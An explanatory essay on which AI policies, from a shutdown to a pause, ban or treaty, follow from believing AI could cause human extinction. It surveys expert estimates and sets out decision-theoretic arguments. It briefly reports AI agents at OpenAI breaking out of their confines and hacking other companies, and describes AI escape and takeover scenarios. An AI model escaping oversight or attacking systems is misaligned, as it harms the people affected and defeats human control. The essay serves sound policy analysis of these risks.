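# What Policies Follow from Believing That AI Poses an Extinction Risk

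## The 2023 extinction statement and the demand to shut down

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI leads to the death of all humans. Researchers have discussed it since at least 2014, when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Since 2023, the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems have publicly endorsed the idea that AI poses this risk, while continuing to build those systems. This raises the question of which policies someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has to support. Some critics think the obvious answer is switching the systems off, and conclude that a believer who doesn't call for this is confused, hypocritical or insincere.

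The public argument in this form dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, did, as did professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

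The sentence names a priority but no policy. A government can make pandemics a priority by paying for vaccines, policing laboratories or doing both. The organisers seem to have left the choice of policy open on purpose. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they said they wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the worry. One signatory later wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* that the 2023 statement was "very obviously not a pause", nor a call for any particular law or action.

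### The reply by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan

The philosopher Seth Lazar and two writers on AI and its effects, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, replied on the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and asked whether the signatories really think "existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe us all out". If so, the three wrote, the company heads who signed should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments, and the researchers who signed should stop trying to make existing systems safe and call for their elimination.

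Lazar and colleagues did not assert the "if" clause of this conditional. In the next paragraph they said that most signatories probably believe runaway AI "is a way off yet" and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee. They used the conditional to argue that the signatories themselves do not regard the danger as imminent, and that harms already under way, such as concentrated power and growing inequality, should therefore come first. They did not accuse the signatories of hypocrisy or ask for a shutdown.

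The Center's wording supports Lazar and colleagues' reading that the signatories did not consider the risk imminent. Its press release refers to "advanced, future AI systems", and its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of "future AIs". Their inference from "not imminent" to "not urgent" is weaker. Hendrycks countered it in the same press release by noting that the public paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19 and that institutions take time to build. Lazar and colleagues in effect replied that a society that neglects present AI harms gives no reason for confidence that it will handle later ones. The two sides disagree about how far in advance protection must begin, and whether the institutions that handle today's harms would also protect against a future system out of control.

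### Shutdown, pause and ban

The words "existing" and "immediate" matter a good deal here, because different beliefs about which systems are dangerous support different policies.

A **shutdown** means switching off AI systems that already exist. It is the most drastic policy in the debate, and Lazar and colleagues argued that it follows if AI poses an extinction risk.

A **pause** is a temporary halt to training or releasing more capable models. It ends on a set date or when a condition is met. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. The letter did not ask them to turn off existing systems. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the laboratories did not pause.

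A **ban** is a prohibition with no planned end, usually on superintelligence only. **Superintelligence** is AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. "Ban" is a more natural word for this than "very long pause", though either could apply, because the prohibition has no end date and stays in place unless those conditions are met.

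Two more terms describe what would be halted. A **frontier model** is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. **Recursive self-improvement** is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same. It matters to the phrase "immediate successors" because, if each model speeds up work on the next, a system that nobody fears today may soon be followed by one that many people fear.

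A person who thinks the danger lies wholly in future systems has a reason to halt training, but that belief alone gives no reason to switch off a chatbot that has been in use for a year. The demand to shut data centres doesn't separate the two, since companies use them both to run finished models and to train new ones. Each of these policies can also be unilateral, with one company or country adopting it whatever others do, or coordinated, with all adopting it under a shared rule. Lazar and colleagues addressed individual company heads, and many people who believe in the risk answer that a stop by one company would achieve little.

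### Three uses of the conditional

People who agree that belief in imminent extinction would require a shutdown can still reason from there in incompatible directions.

Some people who believe that AI poses an extinction risk demand that development stop. The activist group Stop AI has barricaded OpenAI's premises on these grounds. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* argues that no one can prove mathematically that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could take over human jobs in general, would stay safe as it interacts with the world. It adds that complex machinery always fails in the end, and that the failures would build up towards lethality. The group concludes that the risk of human extinction passes 99% over a long enough period. This belief is not quite the one in the 2023 conditional. Stop AI's case rests on what AGI would eventually do, at a rate the group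 calls unknown, so showing that present models are harmless would not refute it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also starts from the risk, but it compares several scenarios for governing AI rather than going straight to one demand. For each scenario, it examines what would make it viable, its main difficulties and what success would look like.

Others reject the shutdown and, with it, the belief. Their argument is valid: if the belief implies an obligation that we do not have, the belief is false. But it persuades only people who have grounds for rejecting the shutdown that do not already assume the risk is low, and such grounds are hard to find. That a policy would be ruinously expensive does not show that the danger is unreal. Narayanan's later work avoids this problem by starting from the technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, which he wrote with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight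 First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control, and argues that doing so needs no "drastic policy interventions". It derives its modest policy from its low estimate of the danger, so a believer has to answer its description of AI rather than objections to the cost of a shutdown.

A third group argues that since nobody is shutting down, nobody believes the warning. Such suspicion arose as soon as the statement appeared; Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that critics took it for hype. Lazar and colleagues said what believers *should* do, but this inference depends on what believers *would* do, and people often fail to do what their own beliefs require. Smokers who say that cigarettes kill, for example, are usually sincere. This failing is called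 practical inconsistency, which means acting in a way that one's own stated beliefs and aims give one decisive reason not to act. An observer therefore cannot tell from conduct alone whether an executive who keeps the data centres running disbelieves the warning, believes it and acts inconsistently, or believes it and rejects the claim that a shutdown follows.

### The question returns in September 2026

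In 2023, a signatory of the extinction statement could reject the demand to shut down AI development by saying that the danger was far off. Three years later, some people inside the AI companies no longer said that it was.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, posted on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had done research there and, before that, at OpenAI, for three years in all. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he wrote that the developers of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so, and that senior people voice more fear in private than to the press. He accused both employers of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure under which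 it takes place, but did not call it fake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the probability above 10% within the next decade. According to TechCentral.ie, he also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees tend to worry more than junior ones. Anthropic responded that its models have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

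Hubinger's message was more provocative than the resignation because he stayed in his job. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, took him at his word and objected to the company's conduct on that basis. An essay in Down To Earth drew from the companies' statements three reasons why people who believe this keep building AI: the benefits outweigh the risk, nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without having it to study, and rivals would build it anyway.

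All of those reasons are consistent with believing that AI poses an extinction risk. Each is an objection to a **connecting premise**, a further claim that one must add to that belief before a policy such as a shutdown follows. The dispute has therefore moved from whether the risk is real to whether a shutdown follows if it is.

The new statements affirm the old "if" clause less clearly than the headlines suggested. Hubinger's timeframe of a decade leaves room for many generations of models, and the problem he described concerns a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit, came closer to affirming the clause. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That could well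 cover immediate successors, but his claim is about losing control, which might not kill everyone.

### How likely experts think it is

The best evidence on what AI researchers in general believe is a survey that the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The latest round went out in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

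*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording of the main question, which asked how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer in the 2024 round was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A year earlier, the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median doubled while the mean rose only slightly, probably in part because people favor round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the middle respondent from 5% to 10%.

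The researchers' estimates varied widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives 1% and 25% as the quartiles, so a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or lower, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The same survey bears on the claim by Lazar and colleagues that most signatories thought the danger distant. Asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, researchers gave a date of 2042, which was five years sooner than in the 2023 round but still 18 years away. These respondents are not the signatories, but as of late 2024 the wider field does not seem to have expected the immediate successors of existing models to be such machines.

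The survey question counts permanent disempowerment along with death, so the figures do not give a probability of extinction alone. It also sets no time limit. AI Impacts itself thinks the sample includes too few researchers from frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reported a deeper objection from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute. She says a scientific claim has to be open to disproof, and she does not think the predictions of doom meet that standard. The survey numbers are judgements about an unprecedented event, so they cannot be checked against past cases.

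A person's own estimate of the probability of such an outcome is informally called **P(doom)**, and these estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two high estimates from autumn 2026, one by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one by Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes an earlier figure from Christiano. At the low end, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

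| Who | Outcome | Time limit or condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Extinction from AI | This century | Near 3% | IDM |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% | Portfolio |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% | TechCentral.ie |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | None given | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
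| Paul Christiano | "Doom" | Shortly after AI reaches human level | 50% | Alexander |
| Marcus Williams | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

Williams's figure assumes that the world does nothing about the risk, and that condition matters most for policy. Most other forecasters do not say what they assume about regulation, and a commenter on Hanania's essay pointed out that some of the optimists may expect governments to ban or curb the technology. Such a forecaster could put the risk at 2% and still support a ban, because the estimate already takes the ban into account.

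## The premises that connect the belief to a shutdown

Lazar and colleagues went from a belief to a demand in two sentences. Once one writes in the steps they left unstated, the argument looks like this:

1. AI may cause human extinction.
2. The systems that could cause it are the systems that a shutdown would switch off.
3. They could cause it so soon that waiting would throw away the chance to prevent it.
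4. Switching them off would make extinction less likely.
5. That reduction in risk is worth more than the shutdown would cost.
6. No other available action would do better.
7. When people face a risk, they should weigh the reduction in risk against the cost and choose the action that comes out best.
8. Therefore the people who run AI systems should shut them down now.

Line 1 is the belief, and lines 2 to 7 are the premises that connect it to a shutdown. A person who accepts line 1 but denies any of the other six can reject the shutdown without contradiction, although the denial may be mistaken or merely convenient. Lazar and colleagues built lines 2 and 3 into their question by asking about existing systems and their immediate successors. They did not mention the other four, so even a signatory who answered "yes" in 2023 would still have had to accept lines 4 to 7 to reach the conclusion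 that a shutdown is needed.

Some believers reject line 7 and reach "stop" with fewer premises. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself and not just because of its results. He allows that a very good reason could justify carrying on. Someone who held the view without that exception could skip lines 4 to 6, because a person who must not take part in a project doesn't have to show that leaving it lowers the risk.

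### When an action beats carrying on

People who do weigh consequences can put lines 4, 5 and 7 into one inequality. Let r0 be the probability of extinction without the action and ra the probability with it. Let L be the loss from extinction and C the cost of the action, in the same units. Carrying on has an expected loss of r0 × L. Acting has an expected loss of ra × L, plus C. So acting is better when

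(r0 − ra) × L > C

How to value L and C is more a question of ethics than of AI, and people answer it very differently. The inequality uses r0, which is roughly what people report as their P(doom), only in the difference between r0 and ra. So someone who puts the risk at 50% has no reason here to take an action that they think would leave it unchanged, while someone who puts it at 1% may have a good reason to take an action that halves it, if C is small.

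Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, seems close to the second position. He endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the endorsement, which appears on the book's website in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but thinks the book's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration.

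The two probabilities must describe futures that differ only in whether the action is taken, and published estimates often don't. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano 2026) reprints three public lectures that Paul Christiano gave in November 2026. According to his hosts' introduction, he thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will do better, but expects the risk to stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies. The coin-flip estimate is for takeover rather than extinction, and it leaves out the precautions he already expects, so it isn't his r0 for a policy added to them.

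The period over which risk is measured also matters. If a ten-year pause only delays the same danger by ten years, it greatly lowers the risk for the coming decade without changing the risk for the century, so a supporter and an opponent of the pause could each cite a correct figure.

C covers everything lost or spent through the action, including the good that the halted systems would have done and the means of enforcing the halt. It varies enormously between policies. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander considers a scheme under which chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. He guesses that this would add a few percent to the price of AI chips, at a time when the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. His critics were more worried about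 the surveillance they thought enforcement would require. C would be far higher for the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky has proposed, which he would enforce even at some risk of nuclear war.

People who share a fear can disagree about policy because they disagree about its downsides. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow the training of new models so that safety measures can catch up. In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) agreed with all of Amodei's observations and most of his concerns but strongly opposed the essay. Ronacher, a programmer, worries mainly about what AI will do to everyone who does not work on the closed models that the companies sell. If slowing down would leave those few companies in charge of the technology, someone with that worry would include that outcome in C.

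### Two people who both believe 10%

Believing that AI poses an extinction risk leaves much about policy open, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ruth and Omar both put the probability of extinction at 10% if things go on as they are. They are considering whether one AI company should leave the field and whether the world should adopt a treaty that halts dangerous development.

| | Carrying on | One company leaves | Treaty in force |
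|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 9.9% | 4% |
| Omar | 10% | 10.5% | 4% |

Ruth thinks AI development would be slightly less rushed with one fewer developer. Omar thinks the company's rivals are less careful than it is and would take over its customers and staff if it left. This example assumes that extinction is a loss of 1,000 units, the company's exit a loss of 3 and the treaty a loss of 20.

For Ruth the exit is worth 0.1% of 1,000, or 1 unit, which is less than the 3 it costs, so she opposes it. For Omar it is worth minus 5 units before counting the cost, so he opposes it too. The treaty costs more than six times as much as the exit, but both support it because they think it would work, which makes it worth 6% of 1,000, or 60 units, to each of them. An observer who knew only that they believed in a 10% risk and opposed the exit might wrongly call them both hypocrites.

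If extinction were ten times as bad, a loss of 10,000 units, Ruth's benefit from the exit would rise to 10 units, and she should change her mind and support it if the alternative is to carry on as before. Omar thinks the exit raises the risk, so he should oppose it more strongly, since by his estimate its harm would rise to 50 units. A higher L strengthens the case only for steps that lower the risk, though people sometimes talk as though extinction is so bad that any step against AI must be worth taking.

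Line 6 matters because even Ruth may have a better option than shutting her company down. A company cannot enact a treaty, but it can campaign for one. Suppose there is otherwise no prospect of a treaty, and her company would create a 5% chance of one by staying in business and campaigning. The risk then falls to 9.7% (95% of 10%, plus 5% of 4%), which is lower than the 9.9% she expects if the company exits. If it has to choose between the two, it should stay and campaign. The two options would be equal if the chance of a treaty were just under 2%. This argument does not apply to a company that stays without campaigning.

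A November 2026 dispute between Mowshowitz and Alexander is fairly close to the example. Both support a global pause. By Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks that urging individual companies to stop, whatever their rivals do, would hurt the world's chances if no global pause comes, and that the strategy makes sense only on certain assumptions, such as that alignment is hopeless without a pause. Mowshowitz disagrees.

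The form of the action also affects ra. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of stopping alone. In the version Irving defends, a company halts its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes if nobody follows. Omar's objection that rivals would absorb an exiting company's people and customers is much weaker against this kind of pause, so each design needs its own estimate of the risk.

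### Present systems and future ones

Evan Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, despite his estimate of more than 10%. Anyone who shares his view would have to reject line 2, and therefore the argument for switching off present systems.

Present systems may still add to the danger indirectly, because their sales help pay for training their successors and companies use them in the research that produces those successors. Some activists want governments to destroy every model at or above the level of GPT-4, partly because such a model could in principle begin to automate AI research. This is a better argument for switching off existing systems than the claim that today's chatbots might kill everyone, but it applies much more to some uses of a model than to others. A model that helps a customer write a letter adds a little to its maker's revenue, while the same model working on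 its maker's next training run is part of recursive self-improvement. A believer could therefore ask for limits on using models for AI research but still accept uses such as letter writing.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed halting the training of frontier models for about ten years while letting the public keep the existing ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run a finished model but are of no practical use for training one.

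### Why a future danger can require action now

A person who fears only future systems may still need to act now, because some precautions take years to arrange. Arms control gives a rough idea of how many. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, includes dates for two treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries negotiated START, a nuclear arms treaty, on and off for nine years before signing it in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. SALT I, an earlier arms treaty, took three years from the start of talks in 1969 to signature.

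If governments began talks on AI at the end of 2026 and took as long as START did, a treaty would take effect around the end of 2038. On that timetable, talks would have to begin within a few years even if present systems are harmless and machines don't outdo humans at every task until 2042, the surveyed researchers' date. At SALT's pace, a treaty would be ready to sign at the end of 2029, which is too late if some of developers' current forecasts are right.

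The point at which AI becomes dangerous may also be hard to recognise. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that the key thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing. For the same reason, the draft treaty would forbid activities that bring superintelligence materially closer, not only the final step to it.

The events of 2026 give this some support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, began to break out of their confines at OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, but the public did not learn until August that matters were much worse than the first announcements had implied. Ronacher considers the companies' present systems an annoyance that people can turn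 off once they find them, but adds that OpenAI and Anthropic seem able to completely lose track of what their systems are doing.

The same events support the opposite view, since nobody died and people found out. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, argues this way in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. Korman expects AI to cause security failures that fall well short of extinction, after which people will learn, fight back and, if necessary, stop the development of risky superintelligence. Shapira replied that he could not see who at any of the companies has a button to stop it. Korman answered that another company might raise the alarm and the government might bomb the data centre.

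The invented numbers help show what Korman and his opponents disagree about. The treaty had a benefit of 60 units and a downside of 20. Let w be the probability that, if the danger is real, a clear warning comes early enough for a treaty still to work. Waiting for the warning secures, on average, only a share w of the 60 units. If w is 90%, starting now gains 6 more units but risks the 20-unit downside of a treaty that might have proved unnecessary, so waiting looks sensible. If w is 20%, starting now gains 48 units, more than the treaty's full downside. If starting early incurs that full downside, the two options are equal when w is two thirds. Korman and Yudkowsky could in principle agree on every number except w and still disagree about when to act.

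A warning is also of little use to governments that have not prepared for one, so even a plan to wait for a warning requires a good deal of work now. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, say a treaty between the United States and China has no chance at present. The Senate would have to ratify it, and nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped. They expect a disaster with a large death toll to push the two presidents into a quick deal, and they want the enforcement tools ready before then.

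Automated AI research would shorten any warning, perhaps from years to months, and treaty talks would not speed up to match. A person who expects this should set w lower than the record of older technologies suggests.

### How much of the 2023 assumption is left

Lazar and colleagues wrote that most signatories believed runaway AI was distant and would take an unforeseeable scientific advance. By the autumn of 2026, a number of people who build AI or study its risks had abandoned both beliefs.

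Jacob Coxon described the next year or two as the critical time. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reported that his resignation post had more than 150 million views within days. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, he sees a risk that a swarm of AI models could overthrow a government as early as 2027. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives early 2028 as a tentative median date for superintelligence if nobody slows development.

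These forecasts don't depend on an unforeseeable discovery either. Jurkovic bases his largely on a November 2026 report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, about how far Anthropic has automated its own research. He cites Ryan Greenblatt's extrapolation that research at Anthropic had reached a speed-up that *AI 2027*, a well-known fictional scenario of very fast progress, places in March 2027. Christiano also expects much faster gains within a year or two, for the same reason. On this view, the advance that Lazar and colleagues said nobody could anticipate may be unnecessary, because the companies can make these gains by automating work they already do.

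This is evidence of what some well-informed people expect, but weaker evidence that they are right. Coxon resigned because he was alarmed, and people who are not alarmed seldom announce it publicly. Jurkovic extrapolates from one report on one company, although he says his estimate allows for doubts about the report's reliability. Ronacher does not think the world is anywhere close to an agent that copies itself to other machines to survive. Christiano thinks the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but he notes that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take full control.

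Still, the people who made these forecasts can no longer reject a shutdown by saying the danger is distant. "Existing systems" is still a poor description of what they fear, but "immediate successors" is now a fair one for anyone who expects superintelligence in early 2028, because that leaves time for only a few generations of models. Such a person accepts line 3 and most of line 2, so they must either find fault with the argument elsewhere or accept at least a halt to training.

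Several of them do accept something like a halt. Jurkovic thinks that in many of the futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe will require a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. In his second lecture he explains why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. Neither proposes switching off the models people already use.

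Short timelines also change which actions are available, which makes line 6 harder to judge. To someone who expects superintelligence in 2028, a treaty is more urgent but also less likely to arrive in time. Jurkovic therefore recommends persuading the companies to slow down without any government involvement, or getting California to make them. He would turn to the federal government only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who expected the danger in 2042 could reasonably reverse that order.

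### The case of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares affirm every connecting premise, or a close variant of it. Yudkowsky wrote his article in TIME in response to an open letter, published the same month, that called for a six-month pause. He did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the problem and asked for too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

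Yudkowsky thinks this because nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and an AI that didn't care would use their atoms for something else. It could escape its computers, for instance by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. He also thinks the field would have to succeed at the first real attempt, since a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. People took more than 60 years to get from the idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thinks making a superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long.

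The book makes the same case at length. Astral Codex Ten describes its three parts as the basic argument that AI is dangerous, a story of how a disaster might unfold, and a discussion of what to do. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports the book's claim that the companies make software they do not understand, by methods closer to alchemy than to science. This claim supports line 3 as well as line 1, because people who do not understand a system are less able to tell when it becomes dangerous.

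Yudkowsky is unusually explicit about line 5. He wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. When critics accused him of calling for nuclear strikes, he replied that he meant conventional strikes on a data centre, even if its owner threatens nuclear retaliation, and that he still opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. He also wrote that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war that kills people outright, and that people who propose such a treaty should admit this.

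His willingness to sacrifice so much depends on how certain he is. If extinction is close to inevitable without a treaty, an effective treaty removes most of a nearly 100% risk, and almost any decision rule will favour it. Ruth and Omar have only six percentage points of extinction risk to weigh against a risk of nuclear war. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, does not think the book justifies such certainty. A reader who agrees with Kraus might still want the treaty, but would have to examine its enforcement much more carefully.

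Yudkowsky ended the article with the words "Shut it down". He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He would close the large clusters of specialised chips "where the most powerful AIs are refined", and cap the computing power that anyone may use in training, lowering the cap as methods improve. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where it talks or plans, but he would have dropped even that if it complicated matters. He did not ask developers to switch off every AI system or delete finished models. Closing the clusters might have stopped many of these models from running, but he did not discuss this.

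The draft treaty on the book's website measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use, and clusters by comparison with the H100, a powerful Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Smaller training runs above 10²² FLOP | Allowed after a report to an international agency, which may monitor, refuse or pause them |
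| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| Running finished models on clusters larger than 16 H100s | Allowed at declared sites if inspectors can verify that no forbidden training takes place; otherwise the operator must power down |
| Owning clusters of up to 16 H100s | Allowed outside declared sites, if the owner does not link them into larger clusters or use them for forbidden training |
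| Research that makes frontier models or AI chips more capable | Controlled or forbidden |
| Safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology | The agency's council may grant exemptions by a two-thirds vote |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to declare a computer. The sixteen-chip limit is twice the one that the book called clearly safe. The notes describe all such figures as guesses that need more study.

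Under these rules, many of the chatbots that people use today could stay online. The draft bans building superintelligence and requires a shutdown only where inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. It therefore accepts line 2 in an amended form: the systems that could kill everyone do not exist yet, but nobody can predict which training run will produce the first of them, so large training runs have to stop now. It also accepts line 6. A note to the draft concedes that governments may prefer smaller steps that keep the option of a halt open, but advises against them on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI is nonetheless working on proposals for governments that choose the smaller steps.

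Yudkowsky also directed the demand at governments. He wrote in a 2023 article that many AI researchers expect a catastrophe and keep working because others would carry on without them. He called this "a stupid state of affairs" and proposed that the rest of humanity step in and solve the problem for the whole industry. He did not claim that one company's exit would be enough. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reported that he told the New York Times in 2025 he would call the book a success if it contributed to an effective international treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". He did not expect to get the treaty. In a note added to the 2023 article two days after it appeared, he wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to have other options and that he expected everyone to die.

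## How values and attitudes to risk change the answer

Ruth and Omar disagreed about what would happen if one company left the field, but they agreed about how bad extinction would be. Real people also disagree about how bad it would be and how much good AI could do, so they can agree on every probability and still want opposite policies.

Suppose Ruth and Omar both think superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of making everyone extremely rich. Omar thinks great wealth would make people's lives far better, while Ruth thinks people in rich countries already have most of the benefits money can bring. Omar may accept the gamble and Ruth may refuse it without either reasoning badly. The economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate how much this difference matters.

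### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who decides, on everyone's behalf, how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. By comparison, consumption in the United States has grown by about 2% a year over the past 150 years. If people survive until the planner stops the AI, they keep the income they have reached. To keep the model simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once.

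The planner should continue as long as

g > δ × v

where g is the yearly growth in consumption, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones takes a typical American estimate of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That makes a year of life worth $250,000, or about six times the average consumption of $40,000, so v starts at 6.

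If the risk is 2% a year, running the AI for another year is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption and gaining only 10%, so the planner shuts it down immediately. If the risk is 1%, the loss is 6% and the planner goes ahead. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but a difference this small, well within the range of expert disagreement, can determine whether the planner shuts the AI down immediately or uses it for decades.

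At 1%, the planner still stops eventually. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so v rises, and the planner stops when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly the well-being gained from extra money shrinks as people get richer. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, and people get close to it fairly quickly.

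| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

A planner with logarithmic utility therefore accepts two-in-three odds of survival, while one with γ of 2 insists on 96%.

Jones's second version is closer to the choice that Ruth and Omar face. The planner either adopts the AI or does without it for good, and the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. The highest acceptable risk is 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% when γ is 2, and 1.9% when γ is 3. So if Omar's utility is nearly logarithmic and Ruth's γ is 2, he should accept their 10% risk and she should reject it.

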